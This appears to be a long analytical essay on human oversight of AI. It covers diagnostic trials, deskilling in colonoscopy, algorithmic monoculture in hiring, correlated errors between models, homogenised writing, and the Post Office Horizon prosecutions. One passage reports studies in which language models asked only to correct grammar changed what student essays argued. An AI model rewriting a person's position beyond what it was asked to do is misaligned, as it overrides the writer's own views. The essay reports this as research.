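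The Microsoft study also tested the machine and the physicians separately, so it provides no values for *d* or *f*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial that did put them together. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases, with or without access to the language model GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians could consult the model as they liked and did not have to review a finished answer, so the trial did not test overriding alone. The trial also did not establish why the model helped them so little. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. GPT-4 is several generations old, but even a better model would not help physicians when they reject its correct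 advice.

People and machines have worked together more successfully in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally common. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed with AI and 1.76 without, which shows that the AI procedure was not appreciably worse on this measure but does not establish that it was better. Radiologists had about 44% less reading to do with AI.

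The form of the advice probably helps explain the contrast with the GPT-4 trial. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a marked area with little effort by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly. The Swedish trial did not include a group that relied on AI alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added to the AI's performance.

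Screening also shows how a simple count of right answers can mislead. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports 420 cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group. A rule that declared every woman healthy would have been right 99.2% of the time. To beat that, anyone overruling it would have needed a ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate above 125. The radiologists and their AI caught 80.5% of the cancers and raised false alarms for about 1.5% of healthy women, a ratio of about 54, so they were less accurate than a rule that never finds anything. Their work is valuable because a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm. Anyone who considers it more than about 2.3 times as bad should prefer the radiologists to the rule.

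### Advice changes what the checker sees

An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes suggests that testing how well people do the job alone can overestimate *d*. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The absence of a mark seems to have reassured them.

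Wrong suggestions can mislead people just as badly. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 45.5%.

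Both experiments were small and included far more machine errors than would occur in a screening clinic, so the size of these effects in practice is uncertain. Readers might do worse in a clinic, where errors are rare and readers have less reason to expect one. The effect may not be limited to computer advice. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

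### From reliance to lost practice

So far we have treated the reviewer's skill as fixed, but people acquire skill by doing the work and may lose it when they stop. Once a machine handles the routine cases well, the reviewer makes fewer judgments of her own. With less practice, she gets worse at telling a bad answer from a good one, so *d* falls or *f* rises. Her overrides then do less good, so she has sound reason to defer more often, which leaves her with even less practice. This can happen even to a diligent reviewer making sensible choices at each step, and the loss doesn't show in the results while the machine works well.

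The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. The system then switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

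The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

This was an observational study, and something other than AI may have caused the drop. The later patients were a little younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. They had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so a seasonal change or some other event that winter could be responsible. Doctors still found about 6 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 examinations in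 both periods.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any knowledge. A doctor with 28 years of experience is unlikely to forget within three months what a polyp looks like, but she may have got used to letting the machine search. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when they used such a system. The result is the same for a patient whose adenoma is missed, but a habit of looking less carefully may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

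### Studies that found no loss

Two other colonoscopy studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms and tracked the results for three years. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. Over three years, however, doctors may improve with experience anyway, as Pedersen and colleagues note, and that improvement could hide some damage from AI.

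Pedersen and colleagues, including Mori, who is also an author of the Polish study, ran a trial in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
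| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a change in the odds of finding a polyp from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall, so a fall that large looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible.

Both results may be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. Or perhaps the experienced Norwegian doctors paid little attention to the AI, since it did not raise their detection rate even while it was running. If so, they were unlikely to lose skill from using it.

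The inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose by almost 8 points with AI. The researchers had expected part of this gain to remain afterwards, but practically none did after adjustment for differences between patients. The evidence is thin, because three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Still, it suggests that beginners can get better results with a tool without learning to get those results alone.

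The effect on people still learning a skill may matter more in the long run than the effect on experts. The Polish doctors had worked unaided for decades, and the next generation may never do so. Students who write with a chatbot raise a similar worry. A student who edits a chatbot's drafts still practises noticing clumsy sentences, but she gets little practice in deciding what to argue, and she would need that practice to see when a fluent draft is badly argued. The colonoscopy results are poor evidence of how large the effect on students would be, because finding a polyp is mainly a visual task.

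### Is the loss acceptable?

People have given up skills to machines before without much regret. Hardly anyone can extract a square root by hand, and bridges are no less safe because of that. Someone who defends the loss of diagnostic skill can add that the goal is the patient's health, not the doctor's ability. If doctors with AI find more adenomas than doctors ever found alone, it would be odd to withhold the AI to keep the doctors in practice.

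Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors who use AI lose 6 points on the examinations they perform without it, a rough calculation suggests that the gains outweigh the losses once AI assists with more than about 43% of examinations. But the 8.1 points may be too optimistic, because Pedersen and colleagues cite studies of everyday practice that found little or no benefit. The trials could also have overstated the gain if their doctors had already grown used to AI, because their unaided work, which served as the baseline, would have been weaker.

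The override inequality also supports this side. When a machine is right 99% of the time, even a fully practised expert will seldom reach the required ratio of 99. Keeping her in practice to second-guess individual answers would then be expensive and might do harm.

The opposing argument is that people use these skills to find out that the machine is wrong. A calculator is a special case because arithmetic has a complete specification, the device almost always follows it, and a second calculator can confirm the result. Most wrong answers come from mistyped numbers, which people can catch with a rough estimate. A learned model has no such specification, and its accuracy can fall when the patients, the equipment or the model itself changes. If an update cut a system's accuracy from 99% to 70%, the threshold for a helpful override would drop from 99 to about 2.3, and a competent doctor would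 become very useful. She would also have a fair chance of noticing that the system had become less reliable, which is much easier than identifying the one wrong answer in a hundred.

In colonoscopy, some of the machine's errors come to light even if the doctor doesn't catch them. A laboratory can examine a growth she removes and report that it was harmless. But nobody sends a missed adenoma to a laboratory, and it may stay hidden until it becomes a cancer years later. Follow-up of patients would eventually reveal a rise in such cancers, but too late to help the patients who had already developed them.

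Losing a skill does little harm when there is another way to detect the machine's errors in time, as in arithmetic. Otherwise, some people have to keep the skill, though perhaps not everyone who uses the machine. Testing a diagnostic system, for example, requires cases with known answers, and for many conditions experts supply those answers. A country might manage with a few hundred radiologists who can read a mammogram well unaided, if it had a way to train them once ordinary practice no longer did.

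### Ways to keep the ability to check

The Polish study suggests that having people work without the machine from time to time may not be enough to preserve their skills. After AI arrived, the doctors still performed nearly half of their examinations without it, but their unaided results got worse (if the decline was real). They lacked feedback, because a doctor who overlooks an adenoma during an unaided examination normally never learns of it. Patients examined without AI also miss whatever benefit it would have brought. Practice on recorded examinations with known answers would avoid both problems, although it takes up working time and may not reproduce the pressure of a real clinic.

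Cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept advice, could also keep them in practice. For example, a doctor could search first and the AI could then show what it would have marked, giving her immediate feedback on anything she missed. The patient would benefit from both searches. However, the examination would take longer, and the doctor might still take less care if she knew that the AI would search after she did.

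Independent judgments also make it easier to find the machine's errors. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time and a radiologist 85% of the time, on a question with two answers, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 185 times, and those disagreements will include about 43 of the machine's 50 errors. A third reader who reviews only the disagreements will improve on the machine if she is more than 3.4 times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. If she reviewed every case, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely. In practice the same images are often hard for both the machine and the radiologist, so fewer of the machine's errors will appear among the disagreements. The method fails if the radiologist sees the machine's answer first and goes along with it. Two radiologists who see the same marks from the machine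 are not independent either, and a second opinion from another hospital adds little if that hospital uses the same system.

The Swedish procedure reserves second readings for high-risk images. That is a sensible use of scarce radiologists, but it also means that they read 44% less, and the trial did not measure how this affects their skill. According to ecancer, the trial's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so the results may not apply to radiologists who learn the job using AI.

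Training people to be wary of AI has not solved the problem so far. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given suggestions without them. The course did not fully protect the physicians from the errors, but the trial cannot show whether it helped somewhat, because every participant had taken it.

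Whichever remedy a hospital chooses, it needs to know whether its staff can still do the work. Sánchez proposes regular tests of unaided competence and a record of how often clinicians override the system, though nobody has yet shown that either measure makes patients safer. Override rates are hard to interpret alone, because a rate near zero could mean that the machine is excellent or that nobody is checking it. To tell these apart, a hospital could plant a few wrong answers among the machine's real ones, as the experiments do, and count how many the staff catch. It would need to correct every planted error before it reached a patient. It would also need to plant right answers that look doubtful, because a doctor who rejects everything suspicious would catch all the errors and still fail the inequality's test.

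## What changes when a whole society relies on a few models

A hospital can test how well its staff catch the machine's errors, but the test will not show whether other hospitals make the same errors. That depends on whether they use the same machine, and it matters a great deal to the people affected.

Suppose ten employers each use a screening tool that wrongly rejects 10% of suitable candidates. If the tools' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable candidate is one in ten billion (0.1 to the power of 10). If all ten share one tool, and it gives the candidate the same result each time, the chance is 10%.

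Employers make the same number of mistakes whether they share one hiring tool or use independent ones. If 1,000 suitable candidates apply to all ten employers, they send 10,000 applications and receive about 1,000 wrongful rejections. With independent tools, about 650 people get at least one and hardly anyone gets more than four. The shared tool wrongly rejects the same 100 people at all ten employers. An inspector who measured each employer's error rate separately would find 10% either way.

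Researchers call this kind of shared reliance algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

### When a better tool gives worse results

A shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens, contrary to what the comparison with farming suggests. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this is possible even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring its highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, their rankings are identical, whereas their recruiters would make independent errors.

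A made-up example, simpler than their model, shows how this can go wrong. Two firms hire from a pool with one outstanding candidate and many ordinary ones. A recruiter spots her 60% of the time and the algorithm 80% of the time. A ranking that misses her places her too low for either firm to reach. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring her, averaged over choosing first and second.

| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its recruiter |
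|---|---|---|
| This firm uses the algorithm | 40% | 56% |
| This firm uses its recruiter | 36% | 42% |

Each firm improves its chance of hiring the candidate by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 40% chance, down from 42% when both used recruiters. If the algorithm misses the candidate, both firms miss her, whereas a second recruiter might find her after the first had missed her. The chance that either firm hires her therefore falls from 84% to 80%. It would be 92% if one firm used the algorithm and the other kept its recruiter, but the firm with the recruiter would do better by switching to the algorithm.

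Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces this trap, provided that the rankings meet two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either must be better, on average, than the second choice in the same ranking. Second, a firm that chooses after another must do better when the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking.

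Firms can share an algorithm without doing worse overall if it is accurate enough. If it spotted the outstanding candidate 90% of the time, two firms sharing it would do better than two recruiters, though one firm using the algorithm and the other a recruiter would do best, at 96%. Any loss from sharing may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

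### Who gets shut out

Critics of algorithmic monoculture worry that every employer will reject the same people. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that this objection usually fails for jobs. If 90 firms each hire one person from the same 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking, though sharing one may change which ten. Under a shared ranking, the second-ranked candidate can expect an offer from the next firm, because the first firm has already hired the top candidate. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find when there is only one ranking to examine.

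Their reply assumes a fixed number of jobs. They accept that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set mark, more people would find work under a variety of algorithms, but only because there would then be more jobs. That is an odd description of a job market, but it fits lending better, since a bank can often lend to everyone who reaches its cut-off. In medicine, the number of correct diagnoses isn't fixed. If ten doctors consult the same model about a patient and it misses her disease, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis in her place.

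Hiring records show that rejections are concentrated among the same people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of data from pymetrics, which screened applicants for 156 employers by having them play online games. The company used 555 models for 1,746 positions, and only 42 of the models served more than one employer. But the models drew on many of the same games, and an applicant's results carried over to other applications for up to 330 days. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% failed the screening for all four. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the decisions had been independent, roughly 3% would have failed all four. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% failed every time, compared with about 1 in 6,000 by the same rough calculation. The researchers' own baseline, which allows for differences between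 positions, also underestimated the share of people who failed every screening, regardless of how many positions they applied to.

Some of this excess may be justified, because ten careful recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same unsuitable people. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and the rejections closely followed the pattern expected if each company had decided independently. But the researchers had made those applications about equally attractive, which left the companies little to agree about. The pymetrics records also don't show whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well.

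Still, applying again through the same vendor helps less than it appears to. The researchers had pymetrics run a sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But people applying to a realistic range of positions would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 1 in 1,000, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

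### Whether different models make different mistakes

An employer or a patient might try to solve the problem by consulting models from several companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much variety this adds by comparing the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

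Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so 33% is easy to exceed. But the reason for the agreement matters little to someone who wants a second opinion.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real CVs. Each of twenty firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. When each firm instead had one job to fill, sharing a model benefited applicants, because those who got offers tended to get several and so more often ended up at a firm they liked.

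Taking a vote among models does not remove the errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of legal questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. The majority answer was correct on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Taking a vote among models cannot help when all of them are wrong. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to how often each pair of models failed together predicted that this would happen on only 2.3% of problems. Comparing models two at a time therefore tends to underestimate how often all of them fail at once. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17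 problems (the 95% confidence interval is 3.0% to 8.1%), and any mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

Forecasts allow a more direct comparison with people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the error variance:

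(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The share is 85% for the three models and 47% for three people with a correlation of 0.2, so the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters and the three people about 2.1. One of the models was GPT-4o, which is now old. Newer models make fewer errors, but if the pattern that Kim and colleagues found continues, they will share more of the errors they still make.

### Writing and ideas

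Many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer. If a million people ask for help with a wedding speech, the speeches may all sound alike, even if none contains an error.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who worked with AI did more creative work than people who worked alone, though the gain was fairly small, at 0.27 standard deviations. Their ideas were also much less varied as a group, by 0.86 standard deviations, but that estimate rests on only six results.

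Relying on the same model can improve each person's writing while making everyone's writing more alike, because they all borrow from one source. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. The paper also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, who found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content intact.

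The size of the effect varies widely with the task. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety of meaning to a collection as GPT-4's essays did. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports an extreme case in which only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas for a toy were unique, compared with all of the human ideas. The same review describes a study of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. They played better, but their opening moves became more alike. This convergence is not obviously a loss, because players who discover that an opening is strong have good reason to play it.

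Using several companies' models may not restore the variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave open-ended requests to 25 models and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71% to 82%. Asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river and less often to a weaver.

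Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original paper used answers to unrelated requests as the baseline for these scores. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever writes them. A fairer comparison removed much but not all of the effect. They also dispute that the metaphors fell into two groups, and found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers.

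Product designers can recover most of the variety they lose by using AI to generate ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's ideas for student products with ideas from people on a design course. Ranked by how likely customers said they were to buy, GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely to be in the top 10%. They were also less varied, but pooling several companies' models, giving a model different personas, or generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100 brought the variety close to the human level.

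A firm that wants one excellent product will willingly do this. Someone who wants one good wedding speech has no reason to ask for a hundred, and varied speeches mostly benefit guests who attend many weddings. As in the hiring example, sensible individual choices can leave everyone with less variety.

### Opinions

An assistant can also change what a text argues. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a language model. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use it, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

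A second test avoids this problem. The researchers took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three companies' models revise them using feedback that experts had given the students. The students' own revisions were small and went in different directions. The models made larger changes that pushed the essays in a common direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. When correcting the grammar, a model dropped "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

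These results show what the essays argued, which may differ from what their writers believed. The effect could still matter wherever an institution depends on separate judgments. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. The AI reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on whether a paper was clear and significant. Conferences assign several reviewers to each paper partly so that one person's blind spots don't decide the outcome, and they lose some of that protection if the reviewers consult the same model.

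One good reply to all this is that measurements of variety ignore people who would otherwise have produced nothing. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in an essay for BBVA OpenMind, says AI empowers individuals. Travellers can find their way around a city without knowing its language, and farmers in poor countries can look up a fair price for their crops. All the farmers in a village can see the same correct price without anyone being worse off. Sameness is more worrying where the shared answer may be wrong, or where people would benefit from disagreement.

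### Earlier warnings about dependence

Bryson's essay, written a few years before ChatGPT, helps explain why many people might end up with the same few advisers. When transport was expensive, people bought from a nearby supplier even if a better one existed elsewhere, so many suppliers survived. Technology that lowers such costs lets a few companies dominate, and she suggests that railways and the telegraph had this effect in the late nineteenth century. The same may happen with advice, since a local accountant no longer has the advantage of being close.

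She also warned of societies that are "more homogenous, less innovative, and less diverse", but for a different reason. People who know that governments and companies can monitor them and predict their behaviour may keep unusual ideas to themselves. She did not think this was inevitable, because people design AI systems and governments can regulate them.

Ahuja's *Man and Machine* (2013) reports other writers' more extreme worry that people might come to depend on machines' decisions so completely that they could not survive without them. The machines would then effectively be in control. Ahuja's own concern was the systems already in use, which hid their workings and gave a misleading impression of humanlike intelligence.

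One of Ahuja's examples, taken from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, shows what people lose when they have only one source of information. In October 1960 an American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack, at an alarm level that meant 99.9% certainty. General Slemon, the deputy commander, knew that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York and that the system had been running for only four days. The display also showed no targets. He correctly judged that an attack was very unlikely. The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. Knowing where Khrushchev was helped Slemon because that information did not come from the radar. If an official today gets her alerts, background briefing and second opinion from the same model, she may have nothing comparable to check them against.

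### Two ways public trust can go wrong

Use of AI can keep rising while trust in it stays flat or falls, so widespread use does not prove widespread trust. In the hiring example, both firms adopt the algorithm even though each would prefer that neither had it. Students whose classmates all use AI may be in a similar position.

Trust can also stay high after a system stops deserving it, as it did for years with the software at the centre of Britain's Post Office cases. A company can replace a model for all its users overnight, and if the new version is worse at spotting dangerous combinations of drugs, few patients will be able to tell. People often discover that an adviser is unreliable when someone else disagrees with him. If a patient, her pharmacist and her doctor all consult the same model, they will probably agree, and their agreement will reassure her even though it comes from a single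 source. The participants who judged used-car prices made this mistake on a small scale when matching verdicts from one model reassured them.

A visible mistake can cause the opposite failure, in which people lose trust and refuse good advice. Individuals often abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, and a shared model can fail in front of everyone at once, which may lead the public to blame AI in general. If a scandal over another medical system led Swedish clinics to give up AI in breast screening, they would find about 67 fewer of every 1,000 cancers, judging by the Swedish trial. Radiologists would also have nearly 80% more reading to do, possibly after years of less practice.

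Bryson saw a similar danger in the public's loss of faith in human experts. Nobody can master all human knowledge, so a society that ignores its experts is at a considerable disadvantage, even if some of them have abused their position.

Publicity about failures can correct excessive trust in AI, but it can also cause excessive distrust. News that "AI misdiagnosed patients" gives people a reason to distrust every system, including the good ones. If a report specifies that one model misses a particular cancer on scans from a particular machine, a hospital can stop using the model for those scans and keep using it for others. The hospital could also switch to a competitor's model, but only after someone had checked that it did not miss the same cancers.

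## When the law presumes that computers work: the Post Office cases

Someone who doubts a computer's advice can usually ignore it or look for a second opinion. A defendant whose accuser relies on a computer can do neither, so the law needs a rule on whether the prosecution must show that the computer was working or the defendant must show that it wasn't. England and Wales have tried both rules. Under the second, courts convicted hundreds of people of stealing money that, in many cases, had never gone missing.

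### From proof to presumption

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party who wanted to use a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact had to show two things before a court could admit it. The first was that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The second was that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault could not have affected the document's contents. *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the UK government's call for evidence on whether to change the present law, quotes this test.

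Courts did not always apply this strictly. In December 1992 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled in a shoplifting case called *Shephard* that oral evidence from a Marks & Spencer store detective could satisfy section 69. A letter in Computer Weekly (1993) complained that the detective was also the main prosecution witness and claimed no technical understanding of the computer. The judges considered the machine "of the simplest kind", so their ruling is easier to defend for a shop's tills than for a national accounting network.

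In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. The commission thought that the test would become harder to satisfy as systems grew more complex, and that it missed the usual source of error, people entering the wrong data. It believed that most other computer errors would be obvious. The government agreed, and Lord Williams of Mostyn moved the repeal in the Lords in July 1999 (Hansard, 1999). Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who campaigned for the convicted sub-postmasters, has since said that the repeal happened partly because the Post Office wanted easier prosecutions. His speech is in Parallel Parliament's transcript of two Lords debates, *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026).

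Judges had long presumed that mechanical instruments were in order unless there was evidence to the contrary. When the repeal took effect in 2000, they began to presume the same of computers. A defendant only has to show that the computer may not have been working correctly, and the prosecution must then prove that it was. But to show this, she needs to be able to find out how the computer was working.

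### How a shortfall became a conviction

The Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. The technology company Fujitsu supplied and maintained it. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock they should have. If they counted less than that, Horizon recorded a shortfall.

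A shortfall can result from a theft or from a mistake in the calculation. Suppose a branch receives £2,000 in cash and the Horizon software counts the delivery twice. Horizon's figure for the branch's cash is then £2,000 too high. The sub-postmaster can't find the error by recounting the notes, because it is in Horizon's records.

The Post Office told sub-postmasters that their contracts made them liable for shortfalls. Many paid from their savings. Others falsely declared that the cash was there so they could balance the accounts and open the next day. This gave the Post Office grounds to charge them with false accounting as well as theft. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted most of these cases itself, although it was also the supposed victim. Some defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting, hoping to avoid prison.

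At trial, Horizon's figures showed money missing, and the prosecution did not have to prove that Horizon was working unless the defence could cast doubt on the system. To do that, the sub-postmaster needed records of known faults, of what the software had done at her branch, and of any changes Fujitsu's staff had made to her accounts remotely. Fujitsu and the Post Office held those records. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* describes the general problem that rebutting the presumption takes evidence a party is unlikely to have without access to the system.

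A defendant could ask the court to order disclosure, but she had to say what she was looking for, which was difficult if she didn't know what records existed. Judges often refuse such orders when computer evidence is in dispute, according to IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), which experts wrote at the request of the Ministry of Justice. A defendant who is refused needs the records she asked for to show that there is a reason to see them.

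Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her defence expert suggested ways in which Horizon might have gone wrong, but he could not show that any of them had happened at her branch. The jury convicted her. She went to prison on her son's tenth birthday, when she was eight weeks pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

The Post Office and other authorities prosecuted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. In 2024 Parliament, unusually, quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute. In July 2025 Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of its final report, which covers the harm to the victims and their compensation. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while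 the organisation maintained the fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal, and at least 59 others considered suicide. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation, because the Post Office had also taken money from many sub-postmasters whom it never prosecuted.

It is hard to say how many of these convictions the presumption caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* identifies no case involving a sub-postmaster in which anyone expressly quoted it. The presumption could still have mattered, because a presumption makes it unnecessary to raise the subject it covers. But the Post Office also broke existing rules. Prosecutors had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2021 largely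 because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly and to disclose what it knew.

### What a shortfall proves

Some invented figures show how much depends on a number that the presumption lets everyone ignore. Suppose theft causes a shortfall in 1 branch-year per 1,000, where a branch-year is one branch operating for one year, and software faults cause one in 1 branch-year per 500. Ignore other causes, such as giving a customer too much change. A network of 10,000 branches will then have about 30 unexplained shortfalls a year, 10 from theft and 20 from software. In general,

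chance that a shortfall came from theft = theft rate / (theft rate + fault rate)

Here that is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.002), or one in three. If juries convicted on the shortfall alone, two out of three of those convicted would be innocent.

The presumption in effect sets the fault rate to zero. The formula then gives 0.001 / 0.001 = 1, which would make every shortfall a theft. The table shows how the answer changes as the software improves and the theft rate stays the same.

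| Software faults cause a shortfall in | Share of shortfalls due to theft |
|---|---|
| 1 branch-year per 500 | 33% |
| 1 branch-year per 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 branch-year per 5,000 | 83% |
| 1 branch-year per 19,000 | 95% |
| No branch-year (the presumption) | 100% |

Software that causes a false shortfall in 1 of every 500 branch-years works by most people's standards, since 99.8% of branch-years have no false shortfall. But the Post Office prosecuted branches with shortfalls rather than a random sample, and those branches included every one where the software had caused a false shortfall. Even if Fujitsu had cut the error rate to 1 in 5,000, one shortfall in six would still have been false. A court therefore needs to know how the number of errors compares with the number of crimes that would produce the same evidence, as well as how reliable the system is in general.

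Other evidence can raise or lower the probability of theft. The original figures give odds of theft of 1 to 2. If investigators find cash deposits that are ten times as likely for a thief as for an innocent person, the odds rise to 10 to 2, or 83%. If they instead search thoroughly and find no trace of the money, as would happen with half of thieves and every innocent person, the odds fall to 1 to 4, or 20%. A court that assumes the loss was real may treat the same fruitless search as a sign that the defendant hid the money well.

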